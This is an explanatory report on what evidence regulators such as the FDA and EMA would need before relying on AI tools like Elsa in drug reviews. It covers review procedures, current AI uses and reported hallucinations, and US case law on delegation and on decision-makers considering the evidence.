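# Evidence standards for delegating regulatory judgments to AI systems

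## How medicines are reviewed and what has to be proved

Before a company may sell a new medicine, a public authority examines the company's evidence and decides whether to allow the sale. In the United States, that authority is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs the scientific examination and the European Commission makes the decision. The company sends its studies, data and documents in a file called a submission. The regulator's scientists, called reviewers at the FDA and assessors at European agencies, usually spend most of a year on it.

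Both agencies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in this work. The AI's reliability matters little as long as a person repeats everything it did. A regulator delegates part of its judgment when it relies on an AI's output for that part and nobody redoes the work. An evidence standard for delegation is a rule about what someone must show before the regulator delegates, and it has to fit the work that the AI takes over.

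### An application at the FDA

The main legal sources for a drug review are section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and Part 314 of the FDA's regulations, according to Raver's (2022) slides for the Food and Drug Law Institute. Under them, a company files a new drug application (NDA). Biological products such as antibodies and vaccines have a separate biologics license application. Under the rule in FDA's *New drug and antibiotic regulations part 3*, the applicant must report every investigation of the drug that it sponsored, whether or not the results were favorable, and any other pertinent information it has obtained from any source.

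The FDA divides the process into five phases: filing and planning, the review itself, an advisory committee meeting where there is one, the action, and a post-action phase. For the first phase, *Filing an NDA and receiving an ANDA* (2023), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the agency 60 days from receipt to determine whether the application is complete enough "to permit a substantive review". If the file lacks, on its face, information that section 505 requires, the FDA may refuse to file it, and the review never starts. If reviewers notice during this phase that the applicant has dealt poorly with a scientific concern, they can still accept the application and mark the concern as what the FDA calls a filing review issue, to be examined closely later. The first phase therefore involves judging the science as well as checking that the required documents are there.

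The filed application then goes to several disciplines at once, which Jambhekar (2020) drew as six reviews: medical, statistical, pharmacology, chemistry, microbiology and biopharmaceutical. The medical reviewer weighs the benefits and harms to patients in the trials. The statistician checks whether the results follow from the data, and often reruns the company's analyses. Pharmacologists and toxicologists review the animal studies, the biopharmaceutical reviewer looks at how the body absorbs and clears the drug, and chemists and microbiologists examine how the company makes the drug and keeps it pure. Meanwhile, inspectors may visit factories and trial sites, and reviewers ask the applicant about anything missing or unclear. For some drugs, the FDA also convenes an advisory committee of outside experts, whose vote is not binding.

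An older FDA timetable called for a mid-cycle meeting, at which every discipline reported its findings so far, by the end of month five. Primary reviews were due by the end of month eight, with a supervisor's second signature to follow. For priority applications, the deadlines were the ends of months three and five. The disciplines used to write largely separate reviews. Since October 2023 the FDA has required a shared process and template for drugs with a new active ingredient and for new biologics, though its cancer office may use a different form. The shared review is organized around the key issues in an application and gives all the disciplines' views on each. Slides published by DIA, a professional association for people who develop and regulate medicines, describe an early meeting to scope benefits and risks, a running list of review issues, and joint assessment meetings whose number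 depends on how many issues arise. A project manager and a cross-discipline team leader run the team together.

At the end of a review, FDA staff assemble an "action package" containing all the reviews and other pertinent documents, and pass it through the review team to the official with authority to sign. That official has not reread the submission, and could not, so he or she relies on the reviewers, some of whom relied on summaries by colleagues in other disciplines. A review is already a chain of people relying on one another's work, supported by training, second signatures and open disagreement, and an AI would enter that chain at some point.

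The FDA ends a round of review with either an approval letter or a complete response letter, which tells the company that the agency will not approve the application in its present form and why, according to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. The regulations allow 180 days for the first round but let the agency and the applicant agree on a different period. In practice, the timetable comes from goals that the agency negotiates with industry in return for user fees. In one set of goals, the FDA committed to acting on 90 percent of standard applications for drugs with new active ingredients within ten months of the 60-day filing date, and on 90 percent of priority applications within six months. A company that receives a complete response letter can supply more evidence and start another round. It can also ask for a formal hearing on whether the drug is approvable, under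 the rule that CustomsMobile's *Refusal to approve an NDA* reproduces.

Rejection in the first round is common. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that the agency's drug centre approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, 39 of them (85 percent) in the first round. That percentage overstates first-round success because it includes only drugs that were eventually approved. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* uses applications filed as the base, and its preliminary figures for fiscal year 2024 show first-round approval of 76 percent of priority applications and 68 percent of standard ones. In 2025 the drug centre also sent 19 complete response letters, which give its reasons for not approving an application, concerning 18 novel drugs. The agency began publishing such letters in September of that year, giving outsiders more access to those reasons than they had before.

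Reviewers are also under growing time pressure. The FDA says a pilot scheme of priority vouchers, for companies whose products match national health priorities, aims to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. Reviewers can't meet that target just by working harder, so they would have to divide the work differently, do more of it before the full application arrives, or do less of it themselves.

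### The European route

EMA's *Final programming document 2026–2028* (2026) describes the agency's legal mandate as coordinating the scientific resources that member states place at its disposal. EMA does not employ a large staff of reviewers itself. For a medicine seeking a single EU-wide authorisation, the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), which draws its members mainly from the national agencies, appoints one member as rapporteur and normally a second as co-rapporteur. Each leads a team of assessors that reports to the committee. The committee sends questions to the company and pauses the review timetable while the company answers. It then adopts an advisory opinion for or against authorisation. The European Commission makes the legally binding decision, usually within 67 days, according to Citeline's *European CHMP Opinions and MAA Updates*.

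This procedure is about to change, though less than the size of the reform suggests. The European Parliament gave final approval to a new Regulation and a new Directive on 25 November 2026, and both appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). They enter into force on 23 December 2026, but most provisions apply only from December 2028. Europa Press's *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) lists exceptions, including regulatory sandboxes for unusual products, measures against shortages and an incentive for new antimicrobials. None of them changes the ordinary review, so an application submitted in Europe today goes through the old procedure.

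The EMA expects that from 2028 the scientific assessment will take 180 days instead of 210, and that its committees for human medicines will be cut from five to two: the CHMP and the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, which deals with safety. Under the compromise text of the Regulation from the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission should in principle make its decision within 46 days of the committee's opinion. The text keeps the rapporteur model, in which the committee must appoint a rapporteur and may appoint a co-rapporteur. The second team is therefore customary rather than legally required.

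Three other provisions in the Council of the EU text matter for using AI in the assessment. First, applicants will generally have to submit raw data electronically, especially from their clinical trials, but the agency and its committees can still decide which of those data to examine. European assessors will therefore hold far more data than they have committed to examining. Second, the committee can end an assessment if it considers within the first 90 days that the data are too poor or too immature to complete it, and the applicant then fails to fix the problem in time. Third, the committee's report must give reasons for its conclusions, and the Commission must explain in detail any departure from the agency's opinion. A company that disagrees with the opinion can ask for a re-examination of the points it identifies, based on the data the committee already had.

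### What the product must be shown to do

A statutory standard is what the law requires an applicant to show about a product before it can be authorised. In the United States, a drug's effectiveness must be shown by substantial evidence, which means adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its labelling claims. An application can fail on any one of these elements. The applicant must also have tested the drug adequately for safety and shown that it is safe under the conditions of use in the proposed labelling. Because every drug that has an effect also harms some people, the FDA judges safety by asking whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients who would take the drug.

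US law treats medical devices differently. The riskiest ones need a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, which means valid scientific evidence that the device's probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks and that it works for a significant share of its intended users. Most other devices that need clearance only have to be shown to be substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market, which means that they have the same intended use and are at least as safe and effective. A reviewer applying this second standard spends much of the time comparing the two devices and may never consider how good the older one is.

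The EU judges medicines on quality, safety and efficacy, and the Council of the EU text excludes economic considerations from the decision. Authorities must refuse a medicine if its benefit-risk balance is unfavourable or if the applicant "has not properly or sufficiently demonstrated" its quality, safety or efficacy. The second ground puts the burden of proof on the company, so an assessor who finds a gap in the evidence does not have to show that the medicine is bad.

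### Two meanings of "evidence standard"

In discussions of AI in drug regulation, "evidence standard" can mean the statutory standard that applies to the product. It can also mean how strong the evidence of an AI's reliability must be before a regulator delegates a given task to it. This report is about the second meaning, referred to here as the level of proof. No statutory standard sets this level. Substantial evidence is a test for drugs, and it does not specify how often a human or AI reviewer may miss something.

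Under the statutory standard, a reliable AI cannot make up for weak evidence about the product. If the trials were badly controlled, even a flawless AI reader can only identify the problem faster. The standard also determines which AI mistakes matter. Suppose an AI compares a trial's protocol with its final report to check whether the company changed the main outcome after the trial began. If the AI misses a change, the statistician goes on to evaluate a result that the company may have picked because it looked good, which undermines the finding of substantial evidence. If another AI files a report in the wrong folder, the mistake is inconvenient but soon noticed. The first system should require stronger proof of reliability than the second, even though the two might have the same error rate.

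Agencies have reason to ask for an AI model's certified error rate, even though they don't ask newly hired toxicologists for one, because one model may work on every submission and will tend to miss the same things in all of them. A new toxicologist has a degree, a supervisor who countersigns and a limited number of files, and makes different mistakes from colleagues. The objection that AI is being held to a standard people never had to meet still has some merit.

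### How a language model reviews a document

Most of these systems use a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. The model computes a probability for every possible continuation; software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer piece by piece. To produce a review, the software gives the model instructions, a question and the relevant pages. A submission can run to hundreds of thousands of pages, more than a model can process at once, so many systems use retrieval. The software cuts the submission into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way, finds the closest passages and gives only those to the model. If the search misses the one page that mentions a changed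 outcome, the model cannot take that page into account, and its answer may read just as smoothly as if it had.

An agent adds a loop in which the model's output triggers an action, such as running a search, opening a data file or executing a statistical program, and software feeds the result back to the model, whose next output determines the next action. In the protocol check, an agent might find the protocol and its amendments, extract the main outcome and date from each version, find the outcome in the final report, compare them all and draft a paragraph for the reviewer. This lets it handle questions that no single passage answers. But if it mistakes an earlier amendment for the latest one when extracting the outcomes, the paragraph will be wrong even if every later step is correct.

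## What regulators now use AI for

The FDA and the European medicines agencies use language models mainly to find documents, summarize them and draft text. They have also begun to use the models for work closer to scientific judgment. They have published a good deal about what the tools do but very little about how often the tools are wrong.

### The FDA's pilot and the launch of Elsa

The FDA's agency-wide use of AI began with a pilot for scientific reviewers. In May 2025 the FDA announced that the pilot was complete and that Commissioner Martin Makary had told every centre to start using the technology at once, with full integration by the end of June. The evidence was testimony from two officials. Jinzhong Liu, a deputy director in the drug centre, said that review tasks that used to take three days now took minutes. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque,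 2025) reported that Makary then said in a video that one reviewer had cut two to three days of work to six minutes. The FDA did not say how many reviewers took part in the pilot or which tasks they tried, and it gave no comparison of the AI's answers with their own. pharmaphorum's *FDA announces generative AI pilot and rapid rollout plans* noted how little information the announcement contained.

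Cutting a task from three eight-hour days to six minutes makes it 240 times faster. Neither Liu nor Makary said whether the six minutes included checking the result. With two hours of checking, the task would still be about 11 times faster, but if the reviewer did no checking, the FDA had delegated the task to the AI.

On 2 June 2025 FDA launched Elsa, a chat assistant for all its staff that uses a large language model. The agency said Elsa could compare product labels, write computer code for databases and summarize adverse events (harm to patients during or after treatment) to support safety assessments. It said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of trial protocols, shorten scientific evaluations and identify high-priority targets for inspection. RAPS (2025), the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that around 6,000 employees a week were using Elsa by late June.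 FDA said that more than 70 percent of staff had used it voluntarily by December.

In a privacy assessment that September, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, described two ways staff could use Elsa (HHS, 2025). In general chat, the model answered from its training. In document library mode, the software first searched files the user had supplied, and the model then combined the results with its general knowledge. Elsa had no connection to the FDA's databases at that time, so employees chose every document it worked on and knew which ones its answers were supposed to rest on.

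### Invented studies and the FDA's reply

In July 2025 CNN reported that Elsa had been citing studies that did not exist. Three employees said it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One of CNN's sources said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." CNN's account drew on six anonymous officials, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Deploys Secure Agentic AI Platform to Modernize Regulatory Operations* (2025).

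A reviewer quoted in NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'* said that Elsa had made up FDA guidance documents and quoted them believably enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for the originals. The reviewer had stopped using Elsa to draft company letters that cite guidance. Two senior officials told Al-Faruque that Elsa still named Robert Califf as commissioner after he had left, because the model's knowledge ended in April 2024.

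A reviewer who used Elsa differently was happier with it. They uploaded test reports, asked questions about them, compared them with international technical standards and then confirmed the answers, finding "two minor mistakes". This is encouraging, but it is one person's experience, and the error rate is unknown without knowing how many answers the reviewer checked.

The FDA's public position on whether Elsa hallucinates, or states falsehoods as fact, changed over the summer. In June its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" because the software forces it to cite documents. He later told RAPS that this was true only when staff used document libraries, and that in general chat Elsa could hallucinate like any other large language model. After CNN's report, Walsh acknowledged the problem and described it as common to such models, according to The Decoder's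 *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. An HHS spokesperson told NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training. Makary told CNN that most staff were using Elsa to organize material, such as by finding studies and summarizing meetings. Errors would matter less in that kind of work, but his account is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, which put protocol reviews first.

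Even Walsh's narrower claim is too strong. Forcing a citation ensures that the answer comes with a reference, but the cited passage may not support the sentence, and the search may have missed a more important passage. The library mode also mixes retrieved text with the model's general knowledge, according to HHS, and this mixing can produce invented references. But the complaints come from a handful of anonymous employees and concern a version that the FDA has since replaced several times, so they can't show how often today's Elsa is wrong. None of the FDA's announcements about Elsa includes an error rate.

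### Agents and the HALO data platform

On 1 December 2025 the FDA gave all employees access to AI agents, with use optional. The intended uses included premarket reviews, review validation, surveillance of products already on sale, inspections and meeting management. The agency also opened a two-month contest for staff to build their own agents, so the number of separate tools was likely to grow, and a test of one agent would reveal little about another. The FDA did not explain "review validation". If it means that an AI checks a finished review, the check will be weak wherever the same model helped write the review, because the model may miss the same things twice.

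Counts of AI uses measure growth only roughly. Fierce Biotech's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA in 2025* reports that the FDA's entries in the HHS inventory rose by 148 percent in fiscal year 2025, based on an analysis by the Bipartisan Policy Center. The analysts warned that some of the increase across HHS might come from new reporting rules, and most uses at the agencies they studied were not yet in operation.

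The FDA made a larger change in May 2026, when it released Elsa 4.0 and announced HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), which brings together more than 40 sources of application and submission data from across the agency. Elsa 4.0 can generate documents, analyse numerical data, draw charts, turn scanned pages into searchable text and run agents that staff have customized. The FDA began connecting Elsa to HALO so that employees could query the data without uploading files to each chat.

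This makes Elsa more useful, but its answers are harder to check because a reviewer who no longer picks the files has to ask whether the search covered the right application, the latest amendment and all the relevant studies. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, warns that on a unified platform a retrieval error can spread through the review process instead of staying in one query. Companies also worry that the FDA will use one company's application to inform its review of another's, which it is not allowed to do. The old, separate systems helped prevent this because they were clumsy to use. Turow (2026), in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, points out that staff could now combine such sources by accident. Sridhar Mantha, then the agency's acting chief information officer, answered that the way Elsa connects to data leaves a trace of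 what it retrieved.

The same conference, held by the Food and Drug Law Institute, produced the fullest public account of what FDA staff do with these tools. Officials told the audience that they used AI to:

- black out confidential commercial information before releasing documents to the public
- sort public comments on draft guidance
- look for patterns of fraud and adulteration in a shrimp pilot programme
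- select low-risk facilities for a new one-day inspection
- help assess, from published literature, how toxic a substance is

They also acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about companies' promotional material. As Turow notes, FDA officials had said publicly that the agency did not use AI for enforcement or external communications.

Steven Musser, the associate commissioner for human food research, warned that an AI tool may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without accounting for how well the studies were designed or run. He added that the output can change from one query to the next. Three good trials can outweigh a hundred poor ones, and a drug reviewer can't find substantial evidence of effectiveness by counting papers. Staff can instruct a language model to grade study designs, so Musser's point about study quality is better read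 as a description of the tools in May 2026 than as a permanent limit, though someone would still have to test whether the grades were right.

### The assurance that people check

The FDA's answer to most of these concerns is that its staff verify what the AI produces and make the decisions. Elsa displays a disclaimer that it is an assistive tool, not a "decision maker", and that users should verify its responses. HHS wrote that Elsa "does not independently determine final outcomes". When the FDA deployed AI agents, a spokesperson told the news site STAT that "all outputs from AI are reviewed and validated" by staff before they enter any official action, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*. The FDA made its strongest claim when it introduced Elsa 4.0, saying that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation".

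That last statement is hard to take literally. A reviewer can't inspect the computation that produces a language model's sentence, and checking every input would use up much of the time saved. Presumably staff check some things closely and others lightly. The FDA has not published how much they check or how often they find errors.

Staff who check every sentence of an AI-generated summary can still miss what it leaves out. They can discover an invented study by looking for it. But if a summary of adverse events omits a death, every statement in it may be true, and a reviewer will find the omission only by going back to the data. A reviewer who verifies only the summary has delegated the search for omissions to the AI. The official position that AI makes no regulatory decisions can therefore be correct even when the agency relies on AI for parts of the judgment behind a decision.

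The only accuracy figure that officials gave at the conference was 98 percent, for redacting confidential information. Turow does not report how they defined accuracy. If one passage in fifty were confidential, software that redacted nothing would still classify 98 percent of the passages correctly. A more useful figure would be the miss rate, the share of confidential passages that the software failed to redact. Officials also mentioned REN Bench, an automated framework for testing language model outputs against the FDA's own data, so the agency has some means of measuring errors. However, it has not released results for the tasks that reviewers perform.

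Federal rules have not forced it to. If an agency classifies an AI use as high-impact, a White House memo of April 2025 requires the agency to test the use before deployment, assess its impact and monitor it. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.' It stands out.* found that HHS had put only two of its nearly 450 uses in that category, neither at the FDA. The classification depends on whether the output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An output that staff always verify looks less like a principal basis, so an assurance that staff check a tool's output can help exempt the tool from testing, even if nobody has tested how well they check. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that HHS seemed to be using the phrase "principal basis" as a workaround. HHS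 did not answer FedScoop's questions.

Outside scrutiny has not yet filled the gap. The Center for Reproductive Rights, a legal advocacy group, asked for the Elsa contracts and for records of Elsa's use in drug reviews, including any review of the abortion drug mifepristone, in its *Request Under the Freedom of Information Act* (2025). The HHS inspector general opened a department-wide audit on 2 July 2026 to examine whether HHS's governance of AI meets federal requirements (HHS OIG, *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but has published no findings so far. Even a favourable audit would show that the right procedures exist, but not how often Elsa leaves an adverse event out of a summary.

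It has also been unclear who at the FDA would be accountable for such an error. Makary, Walsh and Mantha, the three officials most closely associated with the tools, had all left by late July 2026. Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategy executive quoted in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026), said it was unclear what leadership and governance structure remained for agency-wide AI. The FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and artificial intelligence, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. A senior official is therefore responsible for the tools again, although the nominee for commissioner, Heidi Overton, was still awaiting confirmation in mid-November.

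The FDA is also short of staff to do this checking. HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them the next month. Athni argues that such sudden cuts could leave the agency unable to verify Elsa's outputs consistently, and that reviewers who rely on AI summaries may gradually lose the skill to spot errors. Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026) reported that the agency still had more than 1,000 openings in November 2026.

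Since 16 November 2026, the FDA has used "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", under an executive order cited on its website (FDA, 2026). The change extends to official correspondence, reports and policy documents, according to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as 'super intelligence' going forward*. The tools and the responsibility for them are unchanged, but anyone following the agency's statements now has to search for both terms.

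### Shared tools in Europe

European regulators have moved more cautiously, and many of the tools they have built are for search. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) describes the tools that EMA and the national agencies use. EU regulators have had access to one of them, Scientific Explorer, since March 2024. It initially searched EMA's scientific advice, the agency's answers to companies that ask how to study a medicine. In 2025 EMA added information on initial applications to market human medicines. An assessor can use it to see how the agency handled a similar question before.

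The Swedish Medical Products Agency offers regulators across the EU a suite of web applications called AI@MPA, which helps assessors navigate product information and find relevant guidelines and published assessment reports. In 2025 the agency added REGULUS, a generative tool that processes documents and answers regulatory questions; PACKSIM, which finds similar drug packages; and SCHEMA, which maps molecules by their structure. Assessors can use SCHEMA to draw on animal and human safety data from known compounds when they consider a new one. This goes beyond search, because someone has to judge whether the two molecules are alike in the way that matters for safety.

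EMA and the national agencies also held workshops in 2025 to find out where else AI might help, and collected 61 candidate use cases. The network will put only the prioritized ones into practice. The 61 cases cover drafting and summarizing, validation and quality assurance, finding information, and various other tasks. For drafting and quality assurance, the network plans a collection of validated prompts (written instructions to a model) that agencies can reuse. A pilot "Prompt Community" is meant to spread expertise in writing prompts. For finding information, the network plans AI assistants that search different sources.

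With shared prompts, assessors in different countries would ask the same question in the same words, and the network could test one prompt far more thoroughly than hundreds written by individual assessors. But a flaw in a shared prompt would reach every agency that used it. EMA does not define "validated" in the report. A prompt's results depend on the model and the documents as well as on its wording, so test results from one model may not hold for its successor.

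The network also adopted a catalogue of AI tools in 2025 so that agencies can see and reuse each other's tools. The listed uses range from taking meeting minutes and processing invoices to screening scientific literature for adverse drug reactions and sorting safety reports by priority. Screening and sorting deserve more attention than their names suggest, because they influence the order in which a safety expert reads material and may cause some of it to go unread.

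EMA gives no accuracy figures for any of these tools in its report. In its survey of research, it identifies remaining gaps in AI tools for regulatory assessment, including model validation, audit frameworks and what would make such tools acceptable for regulatory work. It also lists robustness, testing and continuous monitoring as areas that need investment. These findings concern research, and individual agencies may have tested their own software without publishing the results. Still, there is no established method for validating an AI assessor that a regulator could readily adopt.

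Some regulators elsewhere appear to go further, with tools that would put AI output directly in front of applicants or help assess their applications. At 2025 meetings of the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities, members discussed a chatbot that serves as the first point of contact for clinical trial applications and an AI-assisted tool for structured assessment of the quality of generic medicines. EMA does not name the agencies responsible or report any results, so these examples of regulators' ambitions are not evidence that the tools are reliable.

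### From search to decision

These uses differ in how much of the regulator's reasoning the AI supplies. From least to most, the AI can find material for a person to read, summarize that material, propose a conclusion (such as that a protocol has a defect or a substance is toxic), or decide the outcome. The placements below follow the regulators' own descriptions, and a tool can appear more than once because staff use it for different things.

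| Step | What the AI supplies | Current or planned uses |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Documents or data to read | Scientific Explorer; guideline and package searches in AI@MPA; finding similar molecules with SCHEMA; Elsa queries through HALO; literature screening in Europe |
| Summary | A shorter or reorganized version of the material | Elsa's adverse event summaries and label comparisons; sorting of public comments; document processing with REGULUS; planned European prompts for summarizing |
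| Draft finding | A proposed conclusion or a text containing one | Elsa in protocol review, toxicology and work on warning letters; FDA agents for premarket review and review validation; planned European prompts for quality assurance; the generics assessment tool |
| Decision | The outcome itself | No approval or refusal of a medicine; the FDA's selection of facilities for one-day inspections and its redaction of documents come closest |

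A use that comes early on the scale can still be unsafe. A reviewer can dispute the conclusion in a draft finding, but a failed search may just return a shorter list, which gives the reviewer nothing to dispute. If no one repeats the search, the regulator has delegated it completely, even though a person reads every document on the list.

In inspections, a use of AI that sounds modest can come close to making the decision. The AI identifies facilities that look low-risk, and those facilities become candidates for a one-day screening visit. An official may approve each choice, but if the AI has overlooked a factory's history of contamination, the list will not show it, and the official will have to open that factory's file to find the mistake.

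## What the law allows a regulator to delegate

In law, delegating means giving someone else the legal power to decide. An official who approves a drug based on an unchecked AI summary has delegated part of the judgment in practice, but has not transferred any legal power. Courts have fairly clear rules about who may hold that power, but much looser rules about how much of the work the holder must do, which is where most of the uncertainty about AI lies.

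### From the Secretary to the official who signs

The US drug statute gives the Secretary of Health and Human Services the power to approve or refuse a drug. Under FDA's *Delegations of Authority to the Commissioner of Food and Drugs* (2023), the Secretary has delegated that power to the FDA commissioner, who may generally delegate it further. FDA's *New Drug Applications, Abbreviated New Drug Applications, and their Supplements* (2026) lists by title the officials who may approve each kind of application. The directors and deputy directors of the drug centre, and of its offices for cancer, neuroscience and other fields, may approve any new drug application in their area. The heads of the divisions below them may approve an application only if the drug contains no new active ingredient. Supervisors in the manufacturing offices may approve certain changes to how a company makes a drug already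 on sale. All these officials "may not further redelegate these authorities", so a division director can't delegate the power of approval to a reviewer or a computer program.

The agency's general rules also assume that a person in a post holds the delegated power, and software can't fill a post. FDA's *Policy and Procedures Governing Regulatory and Administrative Delegations of Authority* (2011) defines a delegation as the formal assignment of legal power, "usually to subordinate officials". A delegation has to be in writing and normally goes to a position instead of a named employee. The agency has to consider whether the position's grade is senior enough, and software has no grade. Because the 2026 list names positions, it remains in effect after the departure of Makary, the commissioner who approved it. If a post is empty, FDA's *General Redelegations of Authority from the Commissioner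 to Other Officers* (2025) lets a person officially designated to fill it temporarily use its authority.

The 2011 policy does not cover supervisors' everyday authority to assign work to their staff. Reviewers get their work this way, and most of them have no power to approve anything. An AI that drafts a review is in a similar position, since someone else holds that power. The FDA therefore needs no formal delegation to have Elsa draft a review.

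These documents are internal, so a commissioner could rewrite them by memo. Whether the commissioner could name an AI system as an approving official depends on the statute and on court rulings about delegating power to someone other than a subordinate.

### Why courts distrust outside decision-makers

The leading case, *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission (FCC)* (2004), is about telephone networks. In 1996 Congress told the FCC to decide which parts of their networks established local telephone companies had to share with new competitors. The FCC had to consider, among other things, whether lacking access to a given part would impair a competitor's service. Courts rejected its first two attempts. On the third, the FCC made a provisional national ruling for some equipment and let state regulators depart from it after studying their own markets. The D.C.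 Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down this arrangement.

The court held that a federal official may delegate a power to a subordinate unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise. An agency may delegate to an outside party, even a state government, only if there is affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it. The FCC argued that Congress had not forbidden the arrangement and that judges should defer to its reading of the statute under the *Chevron* doctrine. The court replied that Congress's silence did not give the agency that power. The FCC's argument would be even weaker today because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

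The D.C. Circuit gave two reasons for treating delegation to outsiders differently from delegation to subordinates. When a subordinate decides, the agency is clearly responsible, but when an outsider decides, responsibility is less clear. Outsiders may also have their own goals and drift away from the agency's. Stephenson (2023), a former clerk to the judge who wrote the opinion, adds in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* that an agency caught between powerful companies may be tempted to move the dispute elsewhere. Congress had given the decision to the FCC, and the FCC could not hand off that responsibility.

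An AI is neither a subordinate nor an outside party in the ordinary sense. No one appoints it, and it can't be disciplined or called before Congress. Both of the court's reasons still apply when an AI supplies a judgment, even though one can fairly argue that it is only a tool and that the agency using it is still deciding for itself. A company outside the FDA trained the model, and the company's training choices may affect what the model classifies as a serious harm. If an official defends a conclusion by pointing to the model's output, the applicant can't tell whose judgment it was.

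The part of the opinion most useful for AI covers the help an agency may take from outsiders. An agency may make an outsider's approval a condition of its own approval, if the two are reasonably connected. It may also use outsiders to gather facts, and it may ask them for advice as long as it makes the final decision. The court cited a case in which a federal agency paid a contractor to survey residential treatment centres but decided on certification itself. The FCC described its own arrangement as fact-finding, but the court rejected that description because the states were defining the markets and applying the legal standard to them.

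The same distinction applies in a drug review. An AI that lists every death recorded in the trial data is gathering facts. If it also sorts the deaths into those the drug may have caused and those it did not, it is making a judgment that someone at the agency has to make or adopt. The official may treat the sorted list as advice, but the D.C. Circuit warned that an agency may not "rubber-stamp" other people's decisions under the guise of advice, and that "vague or inadequate assertions of final reviewing authority" will not make an unlawful arrangement lawful. The FCC had told companies that they could ask it to reconsider a state's decision, without promising when or whether it would answer. Elsa's on-screen reminder to verify its responses would be about as weak an assurance if the FDA could not show that anyone verified them.

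Close supervision counts in an agency's favour. In one case the court discussed, a federal board accepted a pass in a private society's examination in place of its own test for actuaries. Judges allowed this as a reasonable shortcut because the board supervised the process throughout. By analogy, the FDA would be in a stronger legal position if it had specified and tested an AI check itself than if it had bought a general assistant and let staff find uses for it.

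In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld an arrangement in which a private company prepares the financial projections that the FCC uses to set charges for a telephone subsidy fund. The challengers argued that the FCC simply accepted the company's projections, but the Court found that the company was subordinate to the FCC, which kept the power to decide. The challenge was constitutional, so the ruling does not settle what a particular statute allows, but it suggests that regularly accepting an adviser's figures is not unlawful in itself.

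### The one who decides must consider the evidence

A decision can be invalid even when the authorized official made it. In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that firms could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence, and that he knew about the matter only from talking to his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that "the one who decides must hear." The Court held that the firms were entitled to try to prove their allegations, and that the order could not stand if they did.

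He allowed the Secretary to have an examiner take the testimony and "competent subordinates" sift and analyse it. But the official who made the findings had to "consider and appraise the evidence which justifies them". The Secretary's statement in the order that he had considered the record did not settle whether he had done so, since an official could then avoid the requirement just by claiming to have met it.

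The 1936 rule came from a statute that required a "full hearing", and the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted the Secretary's task with ordinary executive action. The FDA approves most drugs without a hearing, but a company facing refusal can ask for one. The rule therefore applies most directly to a refusal that follows a hearing. It applies to ordinary approvals only by analogy, although it would be odd if an official needed to know less about a drug to approve it than to refuse it.

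In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court held the Secretary's order in the stockyard dispute void because the firms had not received the full hearing that the statute promised. The Secretary later made a new order, and the firms' lawyers questioned him in court about how thoroughly he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his subordinates. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court ruled that he should never have had to answer. It reasoned that no one may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a verdict, and that an official doing similar work deserves the same respect.

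An FDA case shows how much latitude this leaves. Alexander Schmidt became commissioner on 12 July 1973 and thirteen days later signed two long sets of rules on vitamins and other dietary products. The hearings had produced more than 32,000 pages of testimony, and objectors had then filed over 1,000 pages of formal exceptions and 20,000 letters. Schmidt would have had to read more than 1,500 letters a day to finish them before signing. He also signed many other documents in the same period. The manufacturers accepted that they could not question him about how he had reached his decision, but they asked to question him about whether he had considered the rules himself.

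In *National Nutritional Foods Association v. Food and Drug Administration*, Judge Friendly (1974) refused to allow questioning of Schmidt, the agency's new head, without a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Schmidt needed only to have considered summaries of the objections and the proposed answers and to have talked to his staff, and the court would presume that he had. In Friendly's view, the 1941 decision "took back most or all" of what the 1936 decision had given. He reasoned that government would stop if every new agency head had to reread the files. He also stressed that Schmidt was making general rules. An application for one company's drug is closer to a court case, and a judge might expect more of the official who decides it.

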